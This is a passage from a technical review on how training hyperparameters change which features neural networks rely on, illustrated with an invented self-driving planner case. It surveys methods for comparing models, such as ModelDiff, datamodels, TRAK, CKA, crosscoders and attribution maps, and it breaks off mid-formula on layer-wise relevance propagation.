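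In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training runs on synthetic tasks at equal training loss instead of after equal numbers of epochs. Most differences between learning rates disappeared, which suggests that the learning rate had mainly changed how far training had progressed. Differences between batch sizes remained. The learning-rate result conflicts with the results on language models, where differences persisted at equal loss. It also fits poorly with the results on image classifiers, which differed even though they all classified their training data perfectly. The synthetic tasks may have lacked a misleading feature that was easy to learn. Still, engineers can easily repeat the comparison, because it needs only saved checkpoints with similar training losses.

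### Batch size and SGD noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one batch at a time, so every update includes a random error. With learning rate η, batch size B and variance V between the gradients of single examples, that error has a variance of about η²V/B. To travel the same distance downhill, training needs a number of updates proportional to 1/η. The noise it accumulates on the way is therefore proportional to

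(η²V/B) × (1/η) = ηV/B

This is why researchers often treat the ratio η/B as the strength of SGD noise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a corresponding rule of thumb that SGD follows nearly the same path if an engineer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, theory suggests raising the learning rate only in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

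In the invented case, the team raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 examples. The learning rate should then have risen to 1.2e-3 under the linear rule or 6e-4 under the square-root rule, but the team lowered it to 1e-4, so η/B fell twelvefold and η/√B fell sixfold.

Noise in training can affect which features a network ends up relying on. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on a two-class version of Colored MNIST. They measured reliance on colour using pairs of images that differed in either colour or digit class, but not both. The networks learned colour quickly, and digit class became dominant only later. Smaller batches, which make training noisier, reduced the final reliance on colour.

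Small and large batches might differ in how much their share of rare examples varies. If 1% of the training frames contradict a spurious feature, a batch of 256 contains 2.6 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A batch of 1,024 contains 10.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The standard deviation is therefore about 62% of the average in the small batches and 31% in the large ones. As a result, small batches more often produce updates that push unusually hard against the feature, but also more often produce updates that barely push against it.

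Li and colleagues support their experiment with a theory in which each training example strengthens either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. In the theory, gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while SGD favours the core feature. To prove this, they assume that the two parts already exist, share no neurons, and respond to updates in a fixed way, but real networks are not divided so cleanly.

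Other theoretical results are mixed. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) analyses a simple network that learns to reproduce its input. With any batch smaller than the full dataset, SGD converges to a solution that represents a single training example, which shows that sampling noise can change the kind of solution a network finds. But *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD can also prioritise a shortcut feature. Its simulations use batches of 5,000 examples, so sampling noise may have had little effect on them.

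None of this shows what happens between batch sizes of 256 and 1,024. The theories that favour small batches compare a batch containing the full dataset with any smaller batch, and both invented recipes use batches far smaller than the dataset. Barsbey's team varied the batch size gradually, but apparently only from 3 to 100. In the experiments described earlier, larger batches also made training less sensitive to small disturbances, but that is a separate effect.

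### Weight decay

Weight decay sounds like a way to keep a network simple, but in many modern networks it mainly controls how quickly the weights change direction. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, describe it as a second learning rate. The optimiser AdamW makes updates of roughly constant size, which lengthen the weight vector, while decay shortens it. If λ is the decay setting, the two effects balance when

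length of the weights ∝ √(η/λ)

relative size of each update ∝ √(ηλ)

The relative size of an update is its length divided by the length of the weights. It matters more than the absolute size in layers followed by normalisation, where doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, each update is then a quarter as large relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that, for the same reason, raising the learning rate changes a network's features only if the weights do not grow along with it.

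In the invented case, cutting the learning rate to a third while keeping the same λ would reduce the relative updates by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, once the weights were in balance. But the cumulative decay is only a twelfth as strong under the new recipe, so its networks may never reach that balance. The learning rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the features changed under each recipe.

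The usual values of λ may also be far from the best ones. Kim and colleagues trained language models with many passes over a fixed set of 200 million tokens (pieces of text). Their largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the common default of 0.1. Teams that train driving networks also make many passes over limited data, but Kim and colleagues chose λ by validation loss, and a network with a lower validation loss can be a worse driver.

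### Augmentation and unequal effects

Augmentation trains a network to ignore the differences between an image and its altered copies. The benefit depends on whether those differences matter to the task. Random changes of hue make a network less reliant on paint colour when identifying cars, but could also weaken its response to red lights. The same setting might therefore improve detection of a stopped car whose brake lights are off and worsen recognition of a red traffic signal.

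Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun studied how training choices affect classes unequally in *The effects of regularization and data augmentation are class dependent* (2022). *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) summarises their ImageNet experiments as showing that cropping and colour changes can make a network favour some classes over others. Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on particular classes falls. According to the 2022 paper's title, the effects of regularisation, which includes weight decay, also depend on the class.

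To measure this, *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) compares the gap between the most and least accurate classes with and without augmentation. If accuracies range from 70% to 90% without augmentation and from 60% to 95% with it, the gap grows from 20 to 35 points. A driving team can do the same with slices such as stationary vehicles, cyclists and traffic lights, but it should also check whether any single slice got worse, because the overall gap can hide that.

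More recent work shows that even an augmentation unrelated to any class can favour a spurious feature. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the pixels of their coloured digits, the networks relied more on colour. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that this happens because noise hides weak features more than strong ones. In the model, the main directions in the data retain a share 1 − σ²/β² of a feature with strength β, as long as β is greater than the noise strength σ. A colour signal with β = 4σ keeps about 94%, while a shape signal with β = σ or less is lost. Pixel noise and SGD noise had opposite effects in these experiments, so describing a recipe as having "more noise" is not useful without naming the kind of noise.

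### Loss weights and the optimiser

When a planner learns several tasks, such as predicting a trajectory and a depth map, the gradient in the layers they share is

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where wᵢ is the loss weight of a task and gᵢ the gradient of its loss. The influence of a task depends on the product of the two. For example, if the depth term has a weight of 0.1 and its gradient is 20 times as long as that of the trajectory term, whose weight is 1, it contributes twice as much to the update. The lengths change during training, so the balance shifts even when the weights stay fixed.

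The tasks' gradients can also conflict. If the trajectory gradient is (1, 0) and the depth gradient is (−2, 1), a depth weight of 0.1 gives a sum of (0.8, 0.1). A small step then still lowers the trajectory loss, but 20% more slowly than without the depth term. With a depth weight above 0.5, the step raises the trajectory loss. Changing one task's loss weight can therefore alter behaviour on another task. Lowering the depth weight could also remove a useful side effect, for instance if the shared layers learn the distance to a stopped car mainly because the depth task requires it.

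Engineers should compare the ratios between loss weights. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying every loss weight by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Under Adam it has almost no effect, because Adam rescales the gradients.

A loss can also give examples different weights. Focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. This directly increases the relative weight of contradicting examples, but also that of wrongly labelled ones. In the ResNet18 comparison, focal loss almost matched the effect of the learning rate on Colored MNIST but fell well short of it on MNIST-CIFAR.

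The choice of optimiser redistributes the updates among the weights. Zhang and colleagues study a general form of Adam:

change in a weight = −η × m / (v + ε)^p

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, ε is a small constant, and p is an exponent. Setting p = 1/2 gives Adam, and p = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Suppose v is 1 for a weight that serves a common feature and 0.0001 for one that serves a rare feature. Adam multiplies the second weight's updates by 100 relative to the first's, whereas gradient descent with momentum scales both equally.

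On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger p lowered the loss on typical images but could raise it on the hardest ones, and it also changed which images were hardest. For a planner, a larger p could improve the average error but make errors worse in a rare, hazardous situation. The effect of the learning rate seems less tied to one optimiser. Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern with Adam as with SGD. With an optimiser called PSGD, the accuracy of a ResNet50 on Colored MNIST ranged from 24.2% to 93.1% across learning rates.

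### What theory can and cannot predict

Engineers can use theory to predict some effects of training settings, such as how learning rates transfer between networks of different widths (the number of neurons in a layer). Random initial weights align only weakly with a layer's inputs, and this alignment weakens as the layer gets wider. Weight updates align strongly with the inputs because training computes the updates from them. The same update therefore changes the layer's output more in a wider network.

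A method called μP (maximal update parameterization) corrects for this. For Adam, it divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by m when the network becomes m times as wide. An engineer can then tune the base rate on a small network and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues show an example in which the best base rate for transformers trained on text stays nearly constant across widths.

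Kosson and colleagues found that the reasoning behind μP holds only briefly. In language models, the difference in alignment between narrow and wide layers soon disappeared, so the lower rate made the wide network learn too slowly. Transfer worked well when they also multiplied λ by m, which keeps the product ηλ constant. For a network four times as wide, a learning rate of 3e-4 becomes 7.5e-5 and a weight decay of 0.1 becomes 0.4. The lower rate then acts mainly as a longer warm-up.

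The learning rate also limits the curvature of the loss. For a loss of aw²/2 with curvature a and a learning rate of η, each update multiplies the weight by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, the weight overshoots the minimum by more at every step. When each update uses the full dataset, the curvature of real networks typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. That limit would be about 6,700 for a learning rate of 3e-4 and 20,000 for 1e-4, so a lower rate permits more sharply curved solutions. SGD noise tends to lower the curvature further.

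These results predict a good learning rate and some overall properties of the training path, but not whether a network will recognise a stopped car by its lights or by its distance. Simon and colleagues list the link between the training path and the properties of the finished network as an open problem.

### A hypothesis for the invented case

The invented team can now propose that its new networks may rely on lit brake lights to recognise a stopped car. Most stopped cars in its recordings have them, though exceptions include parked and broken-down cars, and the networks probably learn this easy cue early. Under the old recipe, stronger SGD noise and larger steps may have pushed the networks away from brake lights and towards the car's distance and motion. The ratio of learning rate to batch size is now one-twelfth of its old value, so the new networks may have kept the early cue.

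The hypothesis fits the measured interaction. With only the larger batch, η/√B is 1/2 of its value under the old recipe, and success on the stationary-vehicle routes falls from 85% to 80%. With only the lower rate, the ratio is 1/3 of its old value and success is 78%; with both changes, it is 1/6 and success is 60%. A single quantity could therefore produce the interaction if its effect becomes much steeper at low values. Using η/B instead gives 1/4, 1/3 and 1/12, which puts the first two results in the wrong order, but they differ by less than one route out of 40.

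The evidence for this hypothesis comes from image classification and language models, and it may not carry over to driving. A planner produces trajectories instead of class labels, its loss may not be cross-entropy, and its mistakes affect its later inputs. Researchers have also used ModelDiff, a method described in the next section, to compare what classifiers learn at different learning rates, but those classifiers were not driving models either.

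Less training is a simpler explanation that predicts almost the same result. If networks learn easy cues before harder ones, the new networks may just have stopped earlier in that sequence. For a fixed number of epochs, the sum of all the step sizes is also proportional to η/B, so it fell by the same factor of twelve. Comparing the four combinations therefore cannot separate the effects of weaker noise and less training. The team can separate them by training with the new recipe until the training loss matches the old recipe's. If the late braking disappears, the new networks had probably not trained enough. If it remains, weaker noise becomes more plausible, although weight decay could still be involved.

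Both explanations predict that the new networks brake late mainly for stationary cars whose brake lights are off. The networks may also brake too early for a moving car whose brake lights are on. If brake lights make no difference to when the networks brake, the team should look for another feature.

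## Comparing which features and training examples the two models use

The invented team has not yet tested its guess about brake lights on its own networks. The guess may also be incomplete, because a new recipe can change how a network uses several features at once. So the team needs a way to search for differences without guessing first, and to test each one it finds.

### What counts as a difference between recipes

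In *MODELDIFF* (2022), Shah, Park and colleagues define a difference between two recipes through an edit to the input. Let F be a function that edits an image, for example by adding a patch. Let L₁ and L₂ measure how strongly networks from recipes 1 and 2 favour a chosen class. F is a distinguishing transformation if

average of [L₁(F(x)) − L₁(x)] ≥ ε

average of [L₂(F(x)) − L₂(x)] ≤ δ

where ε is large and δ is small. The averages run over the inputs x and over networks trained with different seeds, so an edit that affects only one unusual network does not qualify.

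One of their experiments compared networks trained with and without random cropping and flipping. Laying a faint spider-web pattern over images raised confidence in the class "spider" by 11% for the networks trained with this augmentation and by 1% for the others (these appear to be percentage points). The web pattern is therefore a distinguishing transformation at ε = 10% and δ = 2%. The augmented networks had apparently learned to use webs as evidence of spiders.

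The definition also admits useless edits, such as invisible pixel changes computed to fool only one set of networks. Shah and colleagues therefore want edits based on a feature that occurs naturally in the data and is meaningful to people. It is impossible to search all possible edits for these, so their method, ModelDiff, finds groups of test images for which the two recipes rely on different training images. A person then works out what the images in each group have in common.

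### Datamodels

ModelDiff builds on a tool that Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Datamodels*. A datamodel predicts how a network will respond to one test image from a list of the images it was trained on. Fitting one takes four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, such as half of it.
2. Train a network on that subset and record its margin on the test image, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest other logit.
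3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were present.

The prediction for a subset is

margin ≈ θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over the training images i in the subset

A prediction probably does not depend on every training image, so the regression penalizes the sum of the absolute weights |θᵢ|, which sets many of them to zero. Each test image gets its own regression, but all the regressions use the same pool of trained networks.

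A sum of weights is a crude description of how a deep network learns, but on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found in 2022 that the margins it predicted had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on new subsets. Large positive weights tended to belong to similar training images of the same class, and large negative ones to similar images of other classes. The weights can also be used to find the training images that a prediction depends on most. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 such images from the 50,000 in the training set was enough to make the networks wrong.

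### From datamodels to a feature

ModelDiff fits datamodels for both recipes on the same training set, so each datamodel weight refers to the same training image under both recipes. Neurons lack this correspondence, since neurons with the same index can have unrelated functions in two networks. Because the method relies on a shared training set, it can compare training settings but would need changes to compare recipes with different data.

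Suppose the training set has three images. For one test image, the datamodel is (3, 4, 0) under recipe 1 and (2, 0, 0) under recipe 2. Shah and colleagues first divide each vector by its length, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, 0). This removes differences in overall strength, so the comparison depends only on the relative influence of the training images.

The next step removes whatever the recipes have in common. If a and b are the normalized vectors, the residual is

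a − (a · b) b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.8, 0)

The first training image influences networks from both recipes, so it does not appear in the residual. The second image remains because it influences only networks from recipe 1.

A real test set gives thousands of residuals. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which they vary most, and each direction u is a weighted combination of training images. To check that a direction separates the recipes, Shah and colleagues compute

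Δ(u) = ‖Θ₁u‖² − ‖Θ₂u‖²

where each row of Θ₁ and Θ₂ is the normalized datamodel of one test image. With u = (0, 1, 0), the test image in the example contributes 0.8² − 0² = 0.64. If datamodels were exact, Δ(u) would measure how much more the outputs of recipe 1 respond when the mix of training images shifts along u.

Finally, the method lists the test images whose residuals align most closely with u. A person compares these images with random images of the same class, guesses the shared feature, designs an edit that adds it to other images, and measures the effect on networks from both recipes. For image classifiers, a model that matches pictures with words can be used to find candidate features. Its candidates for one group of bird images were "yellow", "canary" and "lemon".

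The principal components are needed because estimation errors also leave residuals. Two normalized vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 leave a residual of length √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, even if they differ only because of noise in the regression. Residuals from such errors should point in different directions for different test images, while a feature that one recipe relies on should produce residuals that point in the same direction for many images.

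ModelDiff can find differences between two training recipes even when their models usually make the same predictions. Shah and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 analysis using only test images that the two recipes usually labelled the same way, and the directions they had studied hardly changed (cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.999). A driving team faces a similar situation when its two recipes have nearly equal open-loop error.

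### The effect of learning rate and batch size on CIFAR-10

One of the ModelDiff experiments resembles the invented case. Shah and colleagues trained ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with what they call high SGD noise (a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256) or low SGD noise (a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024). The high-noise networks reached 93% accuracy and the low-noise networks 89%.

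ModelDiff returned a group of two-coloured dogs and a group of trucks seen from the front, with a boxy arrangement of cabin and cargo area. The dogs were harder to interpret because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The team therefore looked for training images that influenced predictions on these dogs much more under one recipe than under the other. They found images of black-and-white objects from other classes that affected those predictions only under low noise.

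This suggested two edits. One adds a small black-and-white patch that loosely resembles a dog's nose, and the other adds a patch with two high-contrast rectangles that resemble windows. The team averaged the effects over all test images and 500 networks per recipe. The main text of the paper and the caption of its figure give different values:

| Patch | Class | Source of the values | Rise in confidence, low noise | Rise in confidence, high noise |
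|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | Dog | Main text | 14% | 9% |
| Black and white | Dog | Figure caption | 11% | 8% |
| Rectangles | Truck | Main text | 7% | 2% |
| Rectangles | Truck | Figure caption | 5.5% | 1.5% |

The main text gives patch sizes of 6 and 8 pixels, but the caption gives none, so the two sets may refer to different sizes. The low-noise networks respond more strongly in both. The evidence is clearer for the truck patch, which has over three times the effect under low noise, because the dog patch also affects the high-noise networks considerably. However, the caption of an appendix figure describes networks with higher noise as more sensitive on average across all classes. This is hard to reconcile with the main text and may be a mistake.

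The result fits the experiments in which lower learning rates left networks more dependent on easy features, but it cannot show which setting was responsible. Learning rate and batch size changed together, as in the invented case. The schedule also changed, because the high-noise recipe halved its learning rate every 20 epochs while the low-noise recipe kept it fixed. In a full 100-epoch run, the "high" rate would have dropped to 0.0125 at epoch 60, below the "low" rate of 0.02.

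Accuracy also differed by four points, so the low-noise networks may have been less well trained. Comparing networks from the same recipes at matched training loss would have helped to separate these explanations. The edits also show only that a network responds to a feature, not that the response causes mistakes, since boxy shapes are often good evidence of a truck.

Shah and colleagues' study of pre-training shows that one change to the training recipe can remove a model's dependence on one feature and add a dependence on another. They trained classifiers to separate land birds from water birds. A yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12% for networks trained from scratch and lowered it for networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Adding a human face to the background raised that confidence by up to 4% for the pre-trained networks and had no significant effect on the others. An engineer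 who tested only the yellow patch would conclude that pre-training had fixed a fault and would miss the new dependence on faces.

### The cost of datamodels and cheaper alternatives

Shah and colleagues trained 50,000 networks per recipe for the CIFAR-10 comparison. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 for their main CIFAR-10 datamodels, at 17 seconds each on one A100 graphics card, or about 59 days in total. In a test on the bird images, datamodels estimated from 5,000 networks had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those estimated from 50,000. But if a planner takes one day to train, even 5,000 runs would take almost 14 years on one machine.

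Datamodels are one form of data attribution, which scores training examples by their influence on a prediction. Other methods need less compute because they avoid retraining. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) does this with three approximations. It first treats the trained network's output as linear in its weights, so that each training example can be represented by its gradient. It then shortens these very long gradient vectors by random projection. Finally, it applies a classical formula, originally for logistic regression, that estimates how the output would change if one example were left out.

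Park and colleagues defined the linear datamodeling score to test attribution methods. A tester trains networks on random subsets of the data, predicts their outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and computes the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. By this measure, TRAK matched datamodels on CIFAR-10 with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time.

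Later results are less favourable to TRAK. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, tried to predict how one particular network would have changed without a random 1% of its training data. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, existing methods reached a correlation of only 0.25, while MAGIC reached 0.96. This is consistent with the earlier claim because the two tests involve different predictions. TRAK estimates the average behaviour of networks trained with the same recipe, which cannot capture the part of a network's behaviour that comes from its seed. MAGIC fixes the seed and the data order, then works backwards through the whole training run to compute the exact gradient of the finished network's output with respect to the weight of every training example.

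For each test example, that calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. Ten networks and 40 test cases would require the equivalent of 1,200 to 2,000 training runs. However, the method works with any single number that depends smoothly on the network's weights, so a team could use the average error on a whole slice of recorded frames and run one calculation per network. MAGIC also requires a training process in which small changes to the data weights have regular effects. Many standard recipes lack this property, so the team might have to modify its recipe and would then be analysing a slightly different one.

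Attribution scores from TRAK could replace datamodels in ModelDiff, since the later steps need only a matrix of scores, but errors in the TRAK scores could carry into the residuals. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK's linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from those with no influence. Using too few random projections, however, can hide influential examples. The paper's theory covers only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many deep networks.

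*Traceprop* (2026) reduces the computation further by saving compressed gradients during training instead of recomputing them afterwards, so a team has to switch the method on before training starts. Its tests used language models.

All of these methods need some changes to work on driving data. Datamodels accept any numerical output, so a team could use the deceleration a network plans on a frame just before braking. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so dropping one of them has little effect. A team should therefore include or drop whole drives and give each drive one weight. If the invented team's hypothesis is right, drives with many lit brake lights should influence planned braking more in the new networks than in the old ones.

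### Why a similarity score does not name a feature

Comparing activations takes much less computing. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. An engineer runs the same n inputs through both networks and records one layer of each. This gives a matrix X with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and a matrix Y for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the most common version is

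CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when pairs of inputs that look alike to one network also look alike to the other.

Reordering the neurons, rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA. Earlier measures based on canonical correlation analysis also stayed the same under any other invertible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such measures give the same result for every pair of representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples. CKA avoids this problem, and it could also match corresponding layers in networks that started from different random weights, which the older measures often failed to do.

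A high score can still hide the difference an engineer is looking for. Suppose each network has a two-neuron layer. In both, the first neuron carries the same strong signal, such as the brightness of the scene. The second neuron carries a signal one tenth as strong, which represents brake lights in one network and distance in the other. If the three signals are uncorrelated, the strong one contributes 10⁴ to the numerator and the weak ones contribute nothing, so

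CKA = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

The networks would brake for different reasons, but the score would be almost perfect.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) demonstrated this weakness in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They removed the principal components of the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest, and counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two seeds. CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted a sentence's sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining difference, detected the change when 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%.

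CKA can also understate similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a result in which moving the activations of a single input far enough reduced the CKA of two otherwise identical representations to almost zero, although the classes remained as easy to separate. There is also no natural threshold for similarity, because CKA values have no intuitive meaning, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out. That paper favours model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection and tests whether the combination still works.

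CKA can still help the team decide which layers to study, provided they compare it with run-to-run variation. Kwok and colleagues used a variant of CKA as one measure of how far two runs of the same recipe diverge. Five networks from each of the two recipes give 20 pairs that share a recipe and 25 that don't. A layer deserves closer study if the pairs from different recipes are clearly less similar there than the pairs that share one. If no layer stands out, the recipes may still differ in a weak but important feature.

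### Crosscoders and other model-diffing tools

Researchers who study language models have developed tools for model diffing, which compares two networks feature by feature. The best known is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It extends the sparse autoencoder from one network to two or more, using a single dictionary of features for all of them.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the equations for a pair. If a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two networks on the same input, the crosscoder computes a list of feature strengths f from both together and reconstructs each network's activations from that list:

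f = ReLU(W [a₁; a₂] + b)

a₁ ≈ D₁f + c₁

a₂ ≈ D₂f + c₂

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The λ term keeps most feature strengths at zero. For a small language model with 960 activations per layer, the dictionary had 30,720 features.

Each feature has one column in D₁ and one in D₂, and the lengths of these columns indicate which network uses it. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) assigns features by their share of the total length. For two networks with layers of equal width, the second network's share of feature j is

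‖d₂ⱼ‖ / (‖d₁ⱼ‖ + ‖d₂ⱼ‖)

A share of 0.5 means equal use. If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, the share is 0.9, and the feature belongs mainly to the second network. The engineer can then look at the inputs that activate that feature most strongly.

These shares can be misleading because the penalty on feature strengths can make shared features appear specific to one model, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* warns. In a common version, the penalty also grows with the length of the columns, so training may shrink a short column to zero even though the network contains the feature. The paper avoids the penalty by keeping only the strongest features in each batch.

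Crosscoders are also biased in the opposite direction, towards shared features over exclusive ones, because a shared feature reduces the error for both networks at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) counters this by reserving part of the dictionary for each network. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

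Most published comparisons involve a language model and a fine-tuned copy of it. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that two driving networks trained separately are harder to compare. It compared a language model that uses only some of its weights for each piece of text with one that uses them all. The features did not separate clearly into those shared by both models and those exclusive to each, as they usually do with fine-tuned copies.

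Separate training also rules out a simpler tool, a sparse autoencoder trained on the difference a₂ − a₁. Subtraction makes sense after fine-tuning because each neuron usually keeps roughly the same role, but two separately trained networks can compute the same function with two neurons swapped. If an input gives (3, 0) in one network and (0, 3) in the other, the difference is (−3, 3) even though the networks behave identically. A crosscoder can handle the swap because it has separate columns for each network.

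A crosscoder trained on one old and one new network would find differences caused by seeds as well as by settings. The team could train a second crosscoder on two networks from the same recipe and count the exclusive features. It could also train one crosscoder on all ten networks and look for features with high shares in all five new ones and low shares in all five old ones, though it is unclear how well crosscoders work with that many separately trained networks.

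There seem to be no published crosscoder studies of image or driving networks, though work on driving may exist under another name. The nearest work on vision is *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trained separate sparse autoencoders on image models such as CLIP and DINOv2. It examined the image patches that activated each feature most strongly and found differences between the models, including features for cultural content in CLIP. With separate autoencoders, however, someone has to match one model's features to the other's. For now, a driving team should treat a crosscoder's results as hypotheses and test them by other means.

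### Painting brake lights in the invented case

The team in the invented example already has a hypothesis, so it can go straight to the last step of ModelDiff, which is editing the input. It takes the 40 routes that have a stationary vehicle ahead, paints lit brake lights on those vehicles, and reruns all ten networks with nothing else in the scenes changed. The table shows the average success rates.

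| Invented case | Original scenes | Brake lights painted on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 85% | 87% | +2 points |
| New recipe | 60% | 82% | +22 points |

The edit shrinks the gap between the recipes from 25 points to 5. If the team had set ε at 20 points and δ at 5 in advance, painted brake lights would count as a distinguishing transformation. The old recipe had less room to improve, but this does not explain the contrast, because the edit prevented 55% of failures under the new recipe (22 of every 40) and 13% under the old one (2 of every 15).

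The team should calculate the change for each network and compare the five changes under one recipe with the five under the other. In closed loop, the painted lights have to stay in place and grow as the car approaches. Where possible, switching on the vehicle's own lights in the simulator is better than pasting a patch onto each camera image, because a network might react to the edges of the patch.

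A different explanation is that bright red lamps simply make the car easier to see. Other edits can separate this from a reliance on brake lights:

| Edit | If the new networks rely on lit brake lights | If they only need a more visible car |
|---|---|---|
| White patches of equal size and brightness on stationary cars | Little change | Earlier braking |
| Lit brake lights on cars moving with the traffic | Braking when none is needed | Little change |
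| Brake lights switched off on stationary cars that had them on | Much later braking | Slightly later braking |

The team should run the same edits on networks from the two intermediate recipes. If reliance on brake lights explains the interaction between the settings, painting brake lights on should help these networks less than it helps networks with both changes. Repeating the edits on new-recipe networks with matched training loss would show whether the reliance fades with further training.

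## What attribution maps can and cannot show

The hypothetical team painted brake lights onto stationary cars to test a guess it already had. An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by its estimated influence on an output, and an engineer can compute it from one trained network and one frame. Comparing the maps of the old and new networks seems to offer a way to find what changed without starting from a guess.

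The output has to be a single number, which for a classifier is usually the logit of one class. For a planner, the engineer has to choose one, such as the deceleration planned for the next second. A map for braking can differ from a map for steering on the same frame.

### How the common methods work

The simplest map is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which takes one pass of back-propagation. It gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, so it misses any influence that has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

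f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If a network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of the input. Similarly, if a planner is already braking as hard as it can because of the car ahead, the gradient for that car may be almost zero.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the actual image x. The score of pixel i is

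IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the output. In practice, the computer averages 20 to 300 gradients. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

For F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller value everywhere on the line between the baseline and the input, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0, which add up to the output of 1. But setting x₂ to zero would also reduce the output to 0, so a score of zero doesn't mean that removing an input would leave the output unchanged. Shapley values give each input 1/2 here, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective.

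Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also presented integrated gradients as the only method of its class that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. These results don't determine which baseline to use. A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, the black parts of a car get no attribution even if the network depends on them.

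Grad-CAM works on the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. If Aᵏ is the k-th activation map and cₖ is the average gradient of the output with respect to its entries, then

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ cₖAᵏ)

Suppose Grad-CAM gives two activation maps the weights c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = −0.2. A position with activations of 4 and 5 scores 2 − 1 = 1. A position with activations of 1 and 5 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. Grad-CAM therefore does not show anything that lowers the output. If an unlit brake lamp makes a planner brake less, the lamp will appear only if the engineer computes a second map for the negated output.

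Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it back layer by layer. In the basic rule, a neuron i with activation aᵢ receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

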